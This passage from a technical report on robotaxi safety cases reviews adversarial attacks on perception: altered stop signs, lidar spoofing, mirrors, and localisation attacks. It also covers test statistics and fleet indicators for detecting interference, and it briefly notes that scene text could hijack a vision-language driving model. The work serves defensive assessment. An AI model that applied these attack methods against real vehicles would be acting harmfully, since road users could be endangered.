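Averaging an attack's success over the whole approach can conceal this difference. In an example from Wang, Xie and colleagues, an attack always fails in the first half of the approach and always works in the second, so its model-level success rate is 50% whether it hides a sign or creates one. At the system level, the hiding attack succeeds 0% of the time and the appearing attack 100%.

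The metrics that Wang, Xie and colleagues propose are more detailed than the simplified formulas. They use the success rate at each distance instead of a single *p*, and they divide the approach into segments, each as long as the distance the car covers in the shortest time it needs to memorise a sign. If that time were 0.4 seconds, a car at 40 km/h would pass through ten segments in about 44 metres. At 5 mph, the speed of the rooftop tests, the same stretch would contain about 50 segments, and 0.9⁵⁰ is only 0.5%. The slow tests may therefore have made the hiding attacks look weaker than they would be at normal road speeds.

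The simplified formula may also underestimate how often hiding attacks succeed, because the moments aren't independent. Glare or an awkward angle that helps the attack at one moment will probably help it at the next. If the attack worked either at every moment of an approach or at none, a hiding attack with *p* = 0.9 would succeed on 90% of approaches instead of 35%.

The researchers counted an attack as a failure if the sign appeared on the display, but a robotaxi at 40 km/h needs 16 metres to brake hard, so it can't stop in time if it first registers the sign 10 metres from the line. Only about six of the ten segments lie beyond 16 metres, and the chance of missing the sign in all six is 0.9⁶, or 53%. The robotaxi would therefore miss the stop on about half of its approaches unless its map contains the sign, in which case it should stop anyway.

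Wang, Xie and colleagues also used their metrics to reassess earlier research. For white-box attacks, average success fell from about 56% at the model level to about 7% at the system level. Some design improvements that had raised model-level success by more than 20 percentage points added only about one point at the system level. A safety team that ranked new papers by headline success rates could prioritize the wrong ones.

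### From a missed sign to a missed stop

In *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023) tested whether hiding attacks make a vehicle cross the stop line. They filmed altered stop signs from 45 to 4 metres away and measured how often each detector found them. They fed those detection rates into a simulated vehicle with tracking, planning and braking. The most successful attack had a model-level success rate of 71.2%, but none of the five combinations of attack and detector made the vehicle run the stop sign in ten runs at each of 25, 30 and 35 mph.

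The tracker explains the result. At 30 mph the simulated vehicle needed about 15 metres to brake. Under one of the attacks, the detector missed the sign from far away but found it in 90.4% of images at distances of 15 to 20 metres. The software was therefore already tracking the sign when the vehicle had to start braking.

The attack also accounts for only about five percentage points of the 71.2%. That figure is an average over distances from 45 metres to 4, and the detector, YOLO v2, could not find even the unaltered sign beyond 20 metres. Averaged the same way, the miss rate for the unaltered sign is about 66%. A safety team reading an attack paper should check how often the detector missed the same sign without the attack.

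The same attack can succeed or fail depending on the vehicle's settings. Wang, Luo and colleagues repeated the 35 mph test of one of the original attacks with tracker settings from two open-source driving systems, Apollo and Autoware.AI. When the vehicle braked at 3.4 m/s², it ran the stop sign in 20% of trials with Apollo's settings and 50% with Autoware.AI's. When it braked at 6.0 m/s², it never ran the sign. A vehicle that brakes gently has to start braking farther from the line, where detectors are less reliable and the attack works better. The robotaxi's developer should therefore test whether the software brakes harder when it registers a sign late.

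A vehicle's speed can help or hinder an attack. *On the Semantic AI Security in Autonomous Driving* (2022) describes simulations in which two stop sign attacks never caused a violation, while a third worked at 10 mph but failed at 15 to 30 mph. A possible reason is that some trackers drop an object after a few missed images in a row, and a slow approach gives the attack more time to cause those misses. With spatial memorization, the vehicle needs to detect the sign only once, and a slow approach gives the camera more chances to do so. The most dangerous speed depends on how the vehicle tracks and stores signs, so the team has to test several speeds.

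Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *How Sensor Attacks Disrupt Autonomous Vehicles*, reviewed 121 papers and mapped the conditions under which a sensor error affects the vehicle's movement. For example, an error may need to last for many images and has to outweigh data from other sensors during fusion. Tracking can help an attacker as well as the vehicle, because it fills the gaps when an attack works only some of the time and may keep a false sign in memory as it would a real one.

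The analysis assumes that the vehicle has separate software modules for perception, tracking and planning. It leaves out end-to-end systems, in which one network turns sensor data into driving decisions. If the robotaxi uses such a system, the team may have no separate tracker to examine for question 5 and would have to rely more on tests of the vehicle's behaviour.

Simulation has limits too. Wang, Luo and colleagues dropped detections at random, at the rates they had measured. On a real road, misses may cluster, which would make a tracker more likely to lose the sign. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) cites the gap between misdetections and system-level effects as a reason to run closed-loop tests on physical hardware.

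For C1, those tests should record where the vehicle stops as well as whether it stops. The 2022 simulations recorded stops, line violations and distance past the line separately, because a vehicle can stop and still end up in the junction.

### Attacks that account for the whole vehicle

Wang, Luo and colleagues have since used these findings to design SysAdv, a method that concentrates an attack on the distances at which the vehicle still has time to stop. In the same simulation, it raised the violation rate by about 70 percentage points on average. One redesigned attack made the vehicle run the stop sign every time at 35 mph, even though its model-level success rate was 62.3%, lower than the 71.2% of an earlier attack that had caused no violations.

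SysAdv works by making the tracker lose the sign. Apollo's settings drop an object after the software fails to detect it in six consecutive images, which takes less than a second. The commercial car that displayed a stop sign for a minute after the researchers hid it would be much harder to attack this way. A robotaxi company must know how long its own software keeps a sign it no longer detects to judge whether SysAdv threatens C1.

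DiffSign, the attack by Ma and colleagues, makes false signs appear. They printed it on a 60-centimetre poster and filmed it from up to 30 metres away. For false stop signs, the model-level success rate was 85.4% in sunshine and 47.8% at night. For a car that remembers signs, applying the simplified formula to the night rate gives a success rate of 99.8% over ten moments. Ma and colleagues also expect memorization to bring the system-level rate to 100%, even at night.

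The researchers also tested DiffSign on two commercial cars, driving each car past the poster ten times in every scenario. Between runs they moved the car away and made sure its memory was clear. The cars displayed the false sign in 97% of runs. One car does not recognise stop signs, so the tests used a 5 km/h speed limit sign and a "Children Crossing" sign. As in the study by Wang, Xie and colleagues, an observer watched the display, so the tests did not establish whether the cars would have braked.

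Ma and colleagues relied on simulation to test attacks involving stop signs. DiffSign made the vehicle stop needlessly in all ten runs, while the appearing attacks published earlier never did. Ma and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to range. SIB, one of the earlier attacks, worked only within about 15 metres, which left too little time to affect the vehicle's decision.

DiffSign doesn't contradict C1, because it doesn't hide real signs. It is strong evidence against a claim that the robotaxi never brakes without cause, unless the software checks each sign against the map. That check may wrongly reject real temporary signs, which aren't on the map.

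In *Dynamic Deception*, Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Gabriel and colleagues (2026) tested a simulated driving system by dressing pedestrians in a pattern that its detector mistook for a stop sign. They found that the attack's success depended on whether the false detection persisted. A single pedestrian never made the vehicle stop in ten runs, and neither did two who stood still. Two who walked alongside the vehicle and stayed in its view made it stop in up to 50% of runs. A car with spatial memorization might need only one brief false detection, so the failure of the weaker versions against this system is little evidence that they would fail against such a car.

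The recent tests on commercial cars fit the earlier calculation, since DiffSign is an appearing attack and needs to succeed only once. Hiding attacks are the ones that threaten C1, and the tests by Wang, Xie and colleagues remain the most relevant evidence on them. Those tests give a company good reason to doubt that a given hiding attack will work on its vehicles, but the company still needs to test the attack.

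### "It did not work on our car"

Suppose the company prints an altered stop sign, drives the robotaxi toward it several times, and the robotaxi stops each time. This refutes the defeater only if the company made enough runs, varied the conditions enough, and copied the attack properly.

If an attack fails in all of *n* independent runs, the highest success rate still consistent with that result, at 95% confidence, is

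1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

| Runs, all without a successful attack | Success rate that remains possible |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

Wang, Xie and colleagues tested each combination three times. That was enough to reveal an attack that works every time, but it could easily have missed one that works a third of the time, which would fail all three runs in about 30% of cases. Even 59 runs without a success, which would put the success rate below about 5% with 95% confidence, may be too few for a robotaxi company. If robotaxis passed an altered sign 100 times a day, a 5% success rate would mean about five missed stops a day for as long as the sign stayed up.

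These figures apply only to the conditions of the test. Fifty-nine runs at noon, at one speed and with one printed sign, provide almost no evidence about the same sign at night. The company should vary the speed, lane, light and weather within the ODD, use several printed copies of the sign, and repeat the tests on each combination of camera and software in the fleet.

A varied test programme has the same problem with averages. Suppose the company makes one run in each of 60 different conditions and the robotaxi stops every time. The 5% limit then applies to the average over those conditions. The runs would have revealed any condition in which the attack always works, but one in which it works half the time has an even chance of going unnoticed. The company should therefore make more runs in the conditions that look most dangerous, such as a fast approach to a sign that the camera registers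 late.

A failed reproduction may also mean only that the company copied the attack poorly. Wang, Luo and colleagues asked the developers of the attacks they studied for source code, but none could provide it. They rebuilt two of the attacks themselves. For the third, SIB, they used sign images from its developers. When they tested one rebuilt attack under its original conditions, it succeeded 61.0% of the time, close to the published 63.5%.

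Against the Faster R-CNN detector, SIB had an overall success rate of only 5.2% and worked only at 40 to 45 metres. Wang, Luo and colleagues suggest that their version of the detector may have differed from the original. A company that saw the same result on its own car could not tell whether its detector was robust or its copy of the attack was weak.

The company should therefore try its copy on the detector from the paper first. The copy's failure on the robotaxi is much stronger evidence for C2 if the copy works on that detector. If it doesn't work there, the failure is not evidence for C2, and the defeater stays open. The company also needs runs with an unaltered sign, to find out how often and how early the camera normally detects it.

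With the map switched on, the robotaxi may stop at an altered sign that its camera never registered, which supports C1 but contradicts C2. Because the map can hide this failure, the company should run the tests with and without it and record the distance at which the camera first registers the sign. If that distance falls from 60 metres to 17, the robotaxi can still stop from 40 km/h by braking hard, but with almost no safety margin left. C2 is then false for that sign, because it requires detection at least 36 metres away.

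Even a careful reproduction covers only the version of the attack that the company tested. SysAdv turned attacks that had never caused a violation into attacks that often did, in the same simulation and against the same detectors. A company that had tested only the original versions would have had accurate results but no warning that the attacks could be improved. Companies can reduce this risk by also testing a version tuned to their own detector and to the distances at which the robotaxi has to brake.

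## Reopening answered attacks, with lidar spoofing as the example

A company that has refuted a defeater may have to answer it again if a later paper improves the attack or a change to the vehicle removes its protection. Lidar spoofing, in which an attacker feeds false signals to a lidar, is a good example because researchers have been proposing defences and finding gaps in them since 2019.

Suppose the robotaxi's safety case contains two more claims:

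- **C5:** The robotaxi rejects false lidar objects.
- **C6:** Another sensor covers a deceived one.

The robotaxi needs lidar to detect other cars at a stop-sign junction, even though lidar contributes little to reading the sign. A false car in the lidar data could make the robotaxi stop short of the line or keep it from moving off again. If the lidar misses a real car, the robotaxi could pull out in front of it.

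### False cars a few metres ahead

A lidar works out distance from the time a laser pulse takes to return, so a well-timed pulse from another source can look like a reflection. In *Adversarial Sensor Attack on LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving*, Cao, Zhou and colleagues (2019) studied whether such pulses could make Baidu's Apollo driving system detect an obstacle that wasn't there. In indoor tests they could reliably add about 60 points to a lidar's point cloud.

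The researchers tried adding points in 100 directions and 100 random patterns, but Apollo never reported an obstacle. When they used their full knowledge of Apollo's detection model to choose the points, the success rate rose to about 75%. They measured this rate by inserting the points into 300 lidar scans from a 30-second drive, with the false obstacle 2 to 8 metres ahead.

The evidence for effects on driving comes only from simulation. One false obstacle made the simulated vehicle slow from 43 km/h to a standstill within a second, and another kept it waiting after a traffic light turned green. The simulator did not model vehicle physics. Stopping that fast requires a deceleration of about 12 m/s², more than an ordinary car can achieve, so the result shows Apollo's decision rather than how a real car would move.

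In 2019, a company could have given three reasons for thinking its robotaxi was safe from this attack. The attacker needed to know the detection model, the attack had worked only on Apollo, and nobody had shown that an attacker could keep a laser aimed at a moving car. All three were reasonable, but each depended on the state of research at the time.

Two of them lasted about a year. In *Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2020) first confirmed that the original attack transferred badly. They optimised 20 attack patterns for a newer version of Apollo, and none worked on either of two other detection models. But they found a weakness common to all three models. A real car a few metres ahead produces about 2,000 lidar points, yet the models accepted about 60 points as a car. A real car can produce that few when something hides most of it, but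 the models didn't check whether anything was in the way.

An attack based on this weakness succeeded about 80% of the time on all three models, and the attacker didn't need to know how they worked. The tests used about 15,000 samples from KITTI, a public dataset of recorded drives. A company that had dismissed the 2019 attack because its model was secret should have reopened C5.

Sun and colleagues also proposed a defence, CARLO, which checks whether a detected car is physically plausible. A solid car blocks laser pulses, so if many pulses seem to pass through it, CARLO rejects the detection. This cut the attack's average success rate to 5.5%. At least 99.5% of the detections it rejected were false, and the few real cars it rejected were all at least 40 metres away. Sun and colleagues also tried a new attack designed to evade CARLO, but the attack failed.

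This was good evidence for C5, but only within the limits of the tests, which placed the false car 5 to 8 metres ahead, used at most 200 false points, and ran on recorded data. The remaining 5.5% also needs an explanation. If a lidar scans ten times a second and the failures are independent, 43% of one-second attacks will get a false car through in at least one scan. The chance that it gets through in three given scans in a row is about 0.02%. The company therefore needs to know how many detections its tracker requires before the robotaxi brakes.

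### The same defence at 30 metres

*Security Analysis of Camera-LiDAR Fusion Against Black-Box Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles* (Hallyburton, Liu and colleagues, 2021) tested CARLO with the false car 30 metres ahead. The attack succeeded almost as often as without CARLO. A distant car takes up less of the lidar's view, so fewer pulses pass through the space it appears to occupy, and CARLO has less evidence that it is false.

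The attack can still cause harm at the longer distance. At 40 km/h the robotaxi in the earlier example needs 36 metres to stop gently, so it would have to brake for a stationary car 30 metres ahead. A company that relied on CARLO should therefore have reopened C5. If its safety case recorded that CARLO had rejected false cars at 5 to 8 metres, an engineer reading the new paper would have seen the gap immediately. If it recorded only that CARLO rejects false objects, the engineer might have thought the new paper repeated an old one.

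CARLO, a defence against appearing attacks, also made a hiding attack possible. An attacker could make laser pulses seem to pass through a real car, and CARLO would then discard that car. In simulated attacks, this worked on more than 40% of cars 50 metres away. Even if C5 held, the company would need a new defeater under its claim that the robotaxi detects real vehicles.

Source code for the defences wasn't available, so Hallyburton and colleagues rebuilt them. Their version of CARLO matched the published results at short range, which makes its failure at 30 metres more convincing. Their version of another defence, ShadowCatcher, performed worse than its developers had reported. Hallyburton and colleagues explain that the developers had tuned it on their test data and given it objects' true positions, which a real vehicle doesn't have. A company should test a published defence on its own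 vehicle before using the defence's success rate to close a defeater.

### When the camera agrees with a false lidar object

C6 has a different history. Cao and colleagues suggested sensor fusion as a defence in 2019, although they noted that it needs most of the sensors to work correctly. Tests by Hallyburton and colleagues at first supported the idea. When they spoofed the lidar without regard to the camera image, the attack generally succeeded less than 5% of the time against three of four fusion models. The fourth model was more vulnerable, but nearly 40% of its detections were false even without an attack.

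The researchers then tried an attack that keeps the two sensors consistent. A single camera measures a car's direction much more accurately than its distance. If the false lidar points lie in the same direction as a real car, the camera and lidar data both show a car in that direction, and the fusion software may accept the false distance. The attacker needs to know roughly where the real car is, but doesn't have to interfere with the camera or know anything about the model.

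All eight perception systems in the study were vulnerable. For seven of them, the researchers simulated more than 75 million attacks on KITTI recordings. They could create a false car for nearly every real car 15 to 40 metres away, and for six of the seven systems they could hide about half of the real cars at 35 metres. These figures overstate what a single attempt would achieve, because a car counted as vulnerable if any of the tested combinations of points and positions worked, and a real attacker might not find one that does.

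A smaller experiment with a real lidar showed that the spoofing device could move the false points steadily nearer or farther. The lidar and the device were both stationary, so the experiment didn't show that the attack works in moving traffic.

The company should still have reopened C6, because the claim rested on the assumption that a spoofed sensor's readings will conflict with those of the other sensors. Here the camera and lidar both detected a car, and only the distance was wrong. The company could narrow the claim to say that another sensor *that measures distance* compensates for a spoofed lidar. Radar measures distance and might support this claim, but the company would have to test the fusion software with all three sensors.

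### Removing real objects, and newer lidars

Later researchers turned from adding objects to removing them. *You Can't See Me* (2022) describes using laser spoofing to remove a real obstacle's points from the lidar data. Most earlier hiding attacks were designed to make the detection model perform worse on data that still contained the obstacle.

C5 doesn't help against such an attack because there is no false object to reject. The paper doesn't contradict C5, so the company should reopen C6 instead and check whether the camera alone would detect the obstacle. That depends on how the software combines the sensors.

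| Fusion rule | Attacker adds a false lidar object | Attacker removes a real object from the lidar data |
|---|---|---|
| Report an object if either sensor detects it | The false object is reported | The camera can still save the detection |
| Report an object only if both sensors detect it | The camera can veto the false object | The real object is lost |

Real fusion software is more complicated, but it involves the same trade-off. If the company answered the 2019 attack by requiring both sensors to agree, it made the robotaxi more vulnerable to removal attacks.

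The lidar itself may also offer protection. According to *A Survey on Adversarial Robustness of LiDAR-based Machine Learning Perception* (2024), an attacker must know a lidar's scanning pattern precisely to synchronise pulses with it. Some newer lidars fire at random intervals, a defence that Cao and colleagues proposed. Others use pulse fingerprinting, which marks each pulse so that the lidar can recognise its own reflections. A company that bought such a lidar had good reason to think it had dealt with the earlier attacks.

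Sato et al. (2024) tested newer lidars with these features. *Navigating Threats* (2024), a survey of physical attacks on lidar, reports that the newer lidars had different weaknesses from the first generation. A new removal attack worked without synchronisation, so random timing alone was no longer a sufficient defence. The company should have reopened any defeater it had closed because of the new lidar's timing.

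*A Secure dToF LiDAR SoC with Dual-Domain Fingerprinting and Event-Driven AFE Circuit* (2026) reports that adaptive attacks have also defeated the pulse fingerprinting used in commercial products, which relies on timing alone. The paper proposes a chip that marks the strength of each pulse as well as its timing. Applied to measured sensor data, this protected 73% of the point cloud during an attack. A pedestrian may still be easy to detect if the unprotected 27% is spread evenly, but may disappear if most of it falls on them. The company would therefore need detection rates for pedestrians and cars before it could use the chip as evidence for C5 or C6.

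The last of the three reasons from 2019 was that nobody had attacked a moving car. Sato et al. (2025) then tested spoofing on moving vehicles. A company that had accepted the risk because aiming seemed too difficult would now have to compare the new tests with its own speeds and roads before relying on that reason again.

### Mirrors and roadside materials

An attacker may not need a laser. Yahia, Alla and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing is Deceiving*, used ordinary flat mirrors to redirect a lidar's own pulses. A mirror can hide an obstacle by sending the pulses elsewhere. It can also create a false one, because the lidar assumes each pulse travelled in a straight line and so puts the reflected object in the wrong place.

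The mirrors cost about $60 in total. The attacker needs general knowledge of lidars and the road, but no access to the vehicle's software. Yahia and colleagues tested the mirrors outdoors with a commercial lidar and on an experimental vehicle running Autoware. The false readings spread through the software and caused unnecessary emergency braking. The researchers also simulated other traffic scenarios.

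This should have reopened C5 for a company that had closed it because spoofing needed expensive equipment or precise timing. Pulse fingerprinting may not help, because the mirror returns genuine pulses from the vehicle's own lidar. The case for reopening C6 is weaker because a camera might contradict the lidar. Yahia and colleagues discuss fusion as a possible defence, along with thermal imaging and light fingerprinting. The company could test fusion by placing a mirror near a stop line on a closed track and checking whether the software rejects the false object.

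In *DisorientLiDAR*, Lao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) instead attacked the vehicle's estimate of its own position. Many autonomous vehicles find their position by matching lidar scans to a map or to earlier scans. The researchers hid important roadside features from the lidar and measured how much worse the matching became. They tested three matching models on KITTI data and found noticeable drift in Autoware's position estimate. They also reproduced the KITTI effects by covering real objects with infrared-absorbing material.

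C3, the claim about the stored map, depends on the robotaxi's position, which C5 and C6 don't cover. If the robotaxi's estimated position is five metres behind its true one, it will stop five metres past the line. If the company had found that its camera misses a certain altered sign, and had accepted the risk because the map covers the miss, then a lidar paper that doesn't cover stop signs at all would be a reason to reopen that decision.

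The attacker needs to know the route and have a copy of the matching model, and the robotaxi may use other sensors to check its position. The company should look at those checks before deciding that C3 is in danger. Later attacks may not need such demanding conditions, however. Lao and colleagues criticise an earlier spoofing attack on localisation because it could affect only specific regions. Less than a year later, *D-SLAMSpoof* (2026) presented a spoofing attack described in its title as "environment-agnostic".

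### A simulated attack on both sensors

The infrared and lidar attack by Khan and colleagues appears to be the most direct challenge to C6, because it is designed to deceive the camera and lidar together. But the attack was only simulated, and the false pedestrian described earlier existed only in edited recordings.

To create one on a road, an attacker would need a clear line of sight from roughly 10 to 100 metres away and would need to coordinate the two false signals to within about 10 to 50 milliseconds. The simulation leaves out the infrared filters on car cameras, how the beam weakens in air, and the difficulty of timing the lidar pulses. Khan and colleagues present one representative result and don't claim the attack would work in all conditions.

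The doubt about their detector, PointPillars, further weakens the result, because Hallyburton and colleagues also list it as using lidar alone. If they are right, the result is another appearing attack on lidar and is evidence about C5 rather than C6.

The company has better reasons to reopen C6. Khan and colleagues describe work by Zhu et al. (2024) in which physical objects interfered with lidar, camera and radar at the same time and could get past the checks between them. Hallyburton and colleagues had already shown that an attacker may need to deceive only one sensor. The company should record the simulated attack and note that a physical demonstration would make it much more serious.

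### What to write down when closing a defeater

In most of these cases, a later paper removed a condition that a company might have relied on. A company can prepare for this by writing down the conditions it relies on when it closes a defeater.

| Condition | What the company might have written | What later removed it | Type of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance | CARLO rejects false cars 5 to 8 metres ahead | The attack worked at 30 metres | Simulated spoofing on recorded drives |
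| Vehicle speed | Nobody has attacked a moving vehicle | Sato et al. tested moving vehicles | Physical tests |
| Equipment cost | The attack needs a laser and specialised electronics | Mirrors costing about $60 | Outdoor tests and a test vehicle |
| Required knowledge | The attacker must know the detection model | An attack that needed no such knowledge | Simulated spoofing on recorded drives |
| Sensor generation | The new lidar fires at random intervals | A removal attack that needs no synchronisation | Tests on newer lidars |
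| Defence relied on | The camera will contradict a false lidar object | False points in line with a real car | Simulation, plus a small test with a stationary lidar |

"Distance" should include both how far away the attacker was and how far away the false or hidden object was, because in the CARLO tests the attacker's equipment could have stayed the same while the false car moved from 8 metres to 30.

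The conditions that matter depend on how the company closed the defeater. If it refuted the defeater with a track test, the result depends on the speeds, distances, sensors and software in that test. If it accepted the risk as residual doubt, the decision probably depends on the attack's cost and the knowledge it requires, because these affect how likely an attack is. If a robotaxi withstood an attack in every relevant test, a cheaper but otherwise identical attack gives the company no reason to repeat the tests. But if the robotaxi failed and the company accepted the risk because the equipment cost $50,000, a $60 version changes the decision.

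The entry for an altered stop sign might read:

> This attack is refuted for camera model A with software version 12. The camera detected the sign from at least 36 metres away in all 59 runs, by day and under headlights, at up to 40 km/h. The attack should be reopened if the camera, its infrared filter, the detector or the maximum speed changes, or if a paper reports success against a similar detector at more than 36 metres.

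An engineer can compare this entry with a new paper in a few minutes, which would be harder if the entry contained only "tested, no effect". Such conditions fit into the template by Gohar and colleagues, so the company wouldn't need a separate system.

When a paper removes one of these conditions, the defeater is open again, but the robotaxi may still be safe. CARLO's failure at 30 metres, for example, wouldn't matter to a company whose radar reliably rejects false cars at that distance. Before closing the defeater again, the company would need to test the radar against false cars at 30 metres, or find an earlier test that covers this.

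A written list will not catch everything. Someone closing the 2019 defeater might have listed the laser's cost and the attacker's knowledge, but probably not the assumption that a pulse from the vehicle's own lidar has travelled in a straight line. The mirror attack violates that assumption. The list also works badly if engineers compare only papers with similar titles, since the paper on localisation affects a stop sign claim. Engineers are more likely to make that connection if the assumptions are listed under each claim, as they are in the claim tree.

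### When the vehicle changes

A company can remove a condition itself, without any new research. Suppose it raises the robotaxi's maximum speed from 40 to 50 km/h. With the same half-second delay and gentle braking at 2 m/s², the stopping distance rises from 36 metres to about 55. The 59 successful runs in the example above only showed that the camera detects the altered sign from at least 36 metres away, so they are no longer enough to refute the defeater, even though the sign and the camera haven't changed.

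A software update can also make an earlier attack result out of date. In 2019, Cao and colleagues could not make Apollo detect a false obstacle without first optimising the spoofed points. A year later, Sun and colleagues found that unoptimised spoofing worked on Apollo 5.0. Their equipment had also improved and could add up to 200 points, so the update may not fully explain the change. Even so, a company that had upgraded Apollo and kept the 2019 result in its safety case would have been relying on a result that no longer held.

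Sun and colleagues tested versions of two detection models saved at different stages of training and found that the attack succeeded more often as the models became more accurate. They suggest that the models were getting better at recognising cars while still failing to account for whether anything was blocking the view. A company therefore has to rerun its attack tests on a new model, even if that model scores better on ordinary driving data.

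The largest changes come from a new architecture. Suppose the company replaces its separate detection and planning software with one driving model that processes both images and language. The old detector could find a stop sign but did not use the text on a nearby board. The new model may read that text, which could then affect whether the vehicle stops. Text in the scene therefore becomes a possible perception attack. Work on command hijacking, such as CHAI (2025–2026), examines how such text can act as an instruction to a model.

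The company may have dismissed earlier papers on misleading text because the robotaxi's detector didn't read text. That reason was sound at the time, but it no longer holds with the new architecture. A search for new publications wouldn't find the problem because the papers are old. The company has to check whether the attacks it ruled out because the sensor or software didn't match now apply.

The important test for C1 is whether text near a stop sign can make the robotaxi drive past it. C1 could be false even if C2 is true, because the camera could detect the sign perfectly and the robotaxi still not stop. Ignoring all text isn't a good solution, because real road signs use words to announce closures, diversions and temporary rules. The company would need to show that the robotaxi obeys genuine instructions and still stops when misleading text contradicts a stop sign.

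The new architecture may also weaken the map as a backup. In the old system, separate software could make the robotaxi stop at a mapped sign even when the camera missed it. If the new model receives the map as one input among many, the same misleading text might cause it to ignore both the camera image and the map. The company can't reuse the earlier estimate that the map fails for one in 100 missed signs, because that estimate came from a system in which the camera and map were largely separate. The company could keep a separate rule that stops the robotaxi at every mapped stop sign, regardless of the driving model's output, but the rule would protect C1 only at those signs.

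## Fleet measurements that could reveal attempted interference

A company may encounter an attack on the road before any paper describes it. Each time a robotaxi passes a stop sign, it can record whether the camera detected the sign and from how far away. An altered sign may leave a pattern in those records that ordinary driving would not. To notice the pattern, the company has to decide in advance what to measure, how large a change matters and which safety case claim the change would weaken.

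### Measurements tied to a claim

*A More Precise Definition for ANSI/UL 4600 Safety Performance Indicators (SPIs)* (Koopman and Kane, 2021) defines an SPI as a measurement with a threshold, tied to a claim in the safety case. UL 4600 now uses this definition. The measurement must come from observation, and comparing it with the threshold gives a yes-or-no answer. A possible SPI for C2 is that the camera detects a mapped stop sign from at least 36 metres away on 99.5% of passes. "The camera misses 1% of signs" is not an SPI, because it doesn't specify whether 1% is acceptable for a vehicle that also has a map.

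Many of a company's measurements are ordinary performance metrics, not safety performance indicators (SPIs). Koopman and Kane give the example of smooth cornering, which passengers value but may have little to do with crashes. An SPI also differs from a safety monitor, which acts inside one vehicle, for example by shutting a system down. Some SPI violations become visible only when the company compares data from many vehicles. If the safety case allows one incident of a certain kind per 100 million kilometres, a single incident may be the allowed one or the start of a trend.

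Lagging indicators count vehicle-level failures that have already happened, such as collisions or stop signs that the robotaxi drove past. Leading indicators give earlier warning, for example by counting stop signs that the camera missed but the robotaxi still obeyed because of its map. According to *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues, 2024), UL 4600 does not accept lagging indicators alone.

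Chapter 16 of the standard requires the developer to build SPIs into the safety case, record SPI violations and use them to improve the vehicle. It also covers using other data to check how well the SPIs predict trouble. Another chapter ties SPI data to the version of the component that produced them. This matters for C2 because a new detector might miss half as many signs as the old one, and pooling the counts from both could hide a rise in misses on the updated vehicles.

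A violated SPI counts against its claim, but an SPI that stays within its threshold does not prove the claim. Ratiu and colleagues explain that an SPI covers only some of the ways a claim can fail. The example SPI for C2 uses only mapped signs, so it would stay within its threshold even if the camera missed every new sign in the city.

Koopman and Kane go further and treat a violation as proof that the claim is false. That works if the threshold matches the claim exactly, but it is too strong for an indicator of interference, which may cross its threshold because of fog or an overgrown tree. The company could instead tie such an indicator to the assumption under C2 that nobody has altered the sign or the light falling on it. In a presentation on UL 4600, Fratrik and Nneji (2020) list checking the safety case's assumptions as one use of SPIs. A violation would then be a reason to doubt the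 assumption and investigate before deciding whether C2 is false.

### Candidate indicators for the stop sign

*Automated Vehicle Safety Update for 2021* (Koopman, 2021) gives the rates of missed detections, false detections and several sensors failing together as examples of SPIs. The more specific indicators below are proposals for the robotaxi.

| Proposed indicator | Attack it might reveal | Innocent causes | Blind spot |
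|---|---|---|---|
| The map contains a sign that the camera does not detect (C2, C3) | A hiding attack on the sign | A removed sign, leaves, glare, an error in the vehicle's position | Signs missing from the map |
| Camera and lidar disagree about a sign (C2) | A hidden sign whose plate still reflects laser light, or a false sign on plain paper | Dirt, worn sheeting, other reflective objects | A sign that the camera misreads as another sign |
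| A sign or object appears or vanishes implausibly (C2) | An attack that works only at some distances or angles | Passing lorries, spray, reflections | An attack that works during the whole approach |
| The sensor signal itself looks abnormal (C2, C3) | Interference aimed at the camera, or at the lidar used for positioning | A dirty lens, vibration, low sun | An altered sign that the camera records perfectly |
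| Anomalies cluster at one place (C2, C3) | Tampering with one sign | Roadworks, a growing hedge, a map error | A brief attack, or attacks spread over many places |

Counting missed signs requires an independent record of where the signs are. *Coordinating Stakeholders in the Consideration of Performance Indicators and Respective Interface Requirements* (Schubert, Loba et al., 2026) discusses the same difficulty with pedestrians at a crossing. A vehicle cannot directly measure how likely it is to miss a pedestrian, so the paper suggests proxies such as the perception model's uncertainty, the weather and the time of day. These proxies may work poorly against an attack, which can leave a model confidently wrong. The map is a better reference for stop signs because it does not depend on what the camera detects today.

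As in the track tests, the company should record the distance of the first detection as well as any misses, because a late detection can contradict C2 even when there are no misses.

Bad conditions and attacks can also occur together. *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026) reports tests of altered stop signs, some in severe sun glare and others in fog and low light. With glare, detection became badly inconsistent at the distances where it mattered most. An analyst who sees glare in the recording therefore can't rule out tampering.

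Lidar could help check for signs that are missing from the map. Street signs in the United States must have retroreflective sheeting, which sends light back towards its source. *Autonomous Shuttles for Last-Mile Connectivity* (2019) notes that such signs generally return a much stronger lidar signal than their surroundings. If the lidar picks up a bright plate beside the road and the camera detects no sign there, the robotaxi can log the disagreement. A false sign printed on ordinary paper might appear in the camera image but return only a weak lidar signal. The company would have to set the intensity threshold separately for each lidar model, because intensity readings depend on the device and its calibration.

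*PhyScout* (Xu, Deng and colleagues, 2024) describes a detector based on objects appearing and disappearing implausibly. The paper sorts existing sensor attacks by the contradictions they create in space and time. Hiding and misclassification attacks often cause "target flickering" because many work only at certain distances and angles. The robotaxi may lose this evidence if its software remembers signs, as most of the commercial cars tested by Wang, Xie and colleagues did. A remembered sign stays on the list of objects while its detections come and go. The company should therefore log the detections before tracking smooths them.

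Signal-level checks test for interference with the camera itself. *AD²* (2026) uses simulated drives with three kinds of interference to test a detector that compares images from three cameras at two successive moments. In one comparison, a blur-based attack was distinguishable from clean images, but the other attacks overlapped with them. A simple blur alarm could therefore miss other interference, and it would not respond to a sharp image of an altered sign.

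The behaviour of other traffic might provide another indicator. *PhySense* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes a detector that checks an object's label against its shape, texture, movement and relations with other objects, and mentions that vehicles slow down at stop signs. If other drivers keep stopping where the robotaxi detects no sign, the company could check for a hidden one. Drivers also stop for congestion and pedestrians, so the company would need many observations before relying on this indicator.

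When a survey adds a stop sign to the map, engineers can also search earlier recordings for robotaxis that passed the sign without stopping. This search comes too late to prevent those missed stops, but it covers some of the new signs that the first indicator leaves out.

### How well published detectors work

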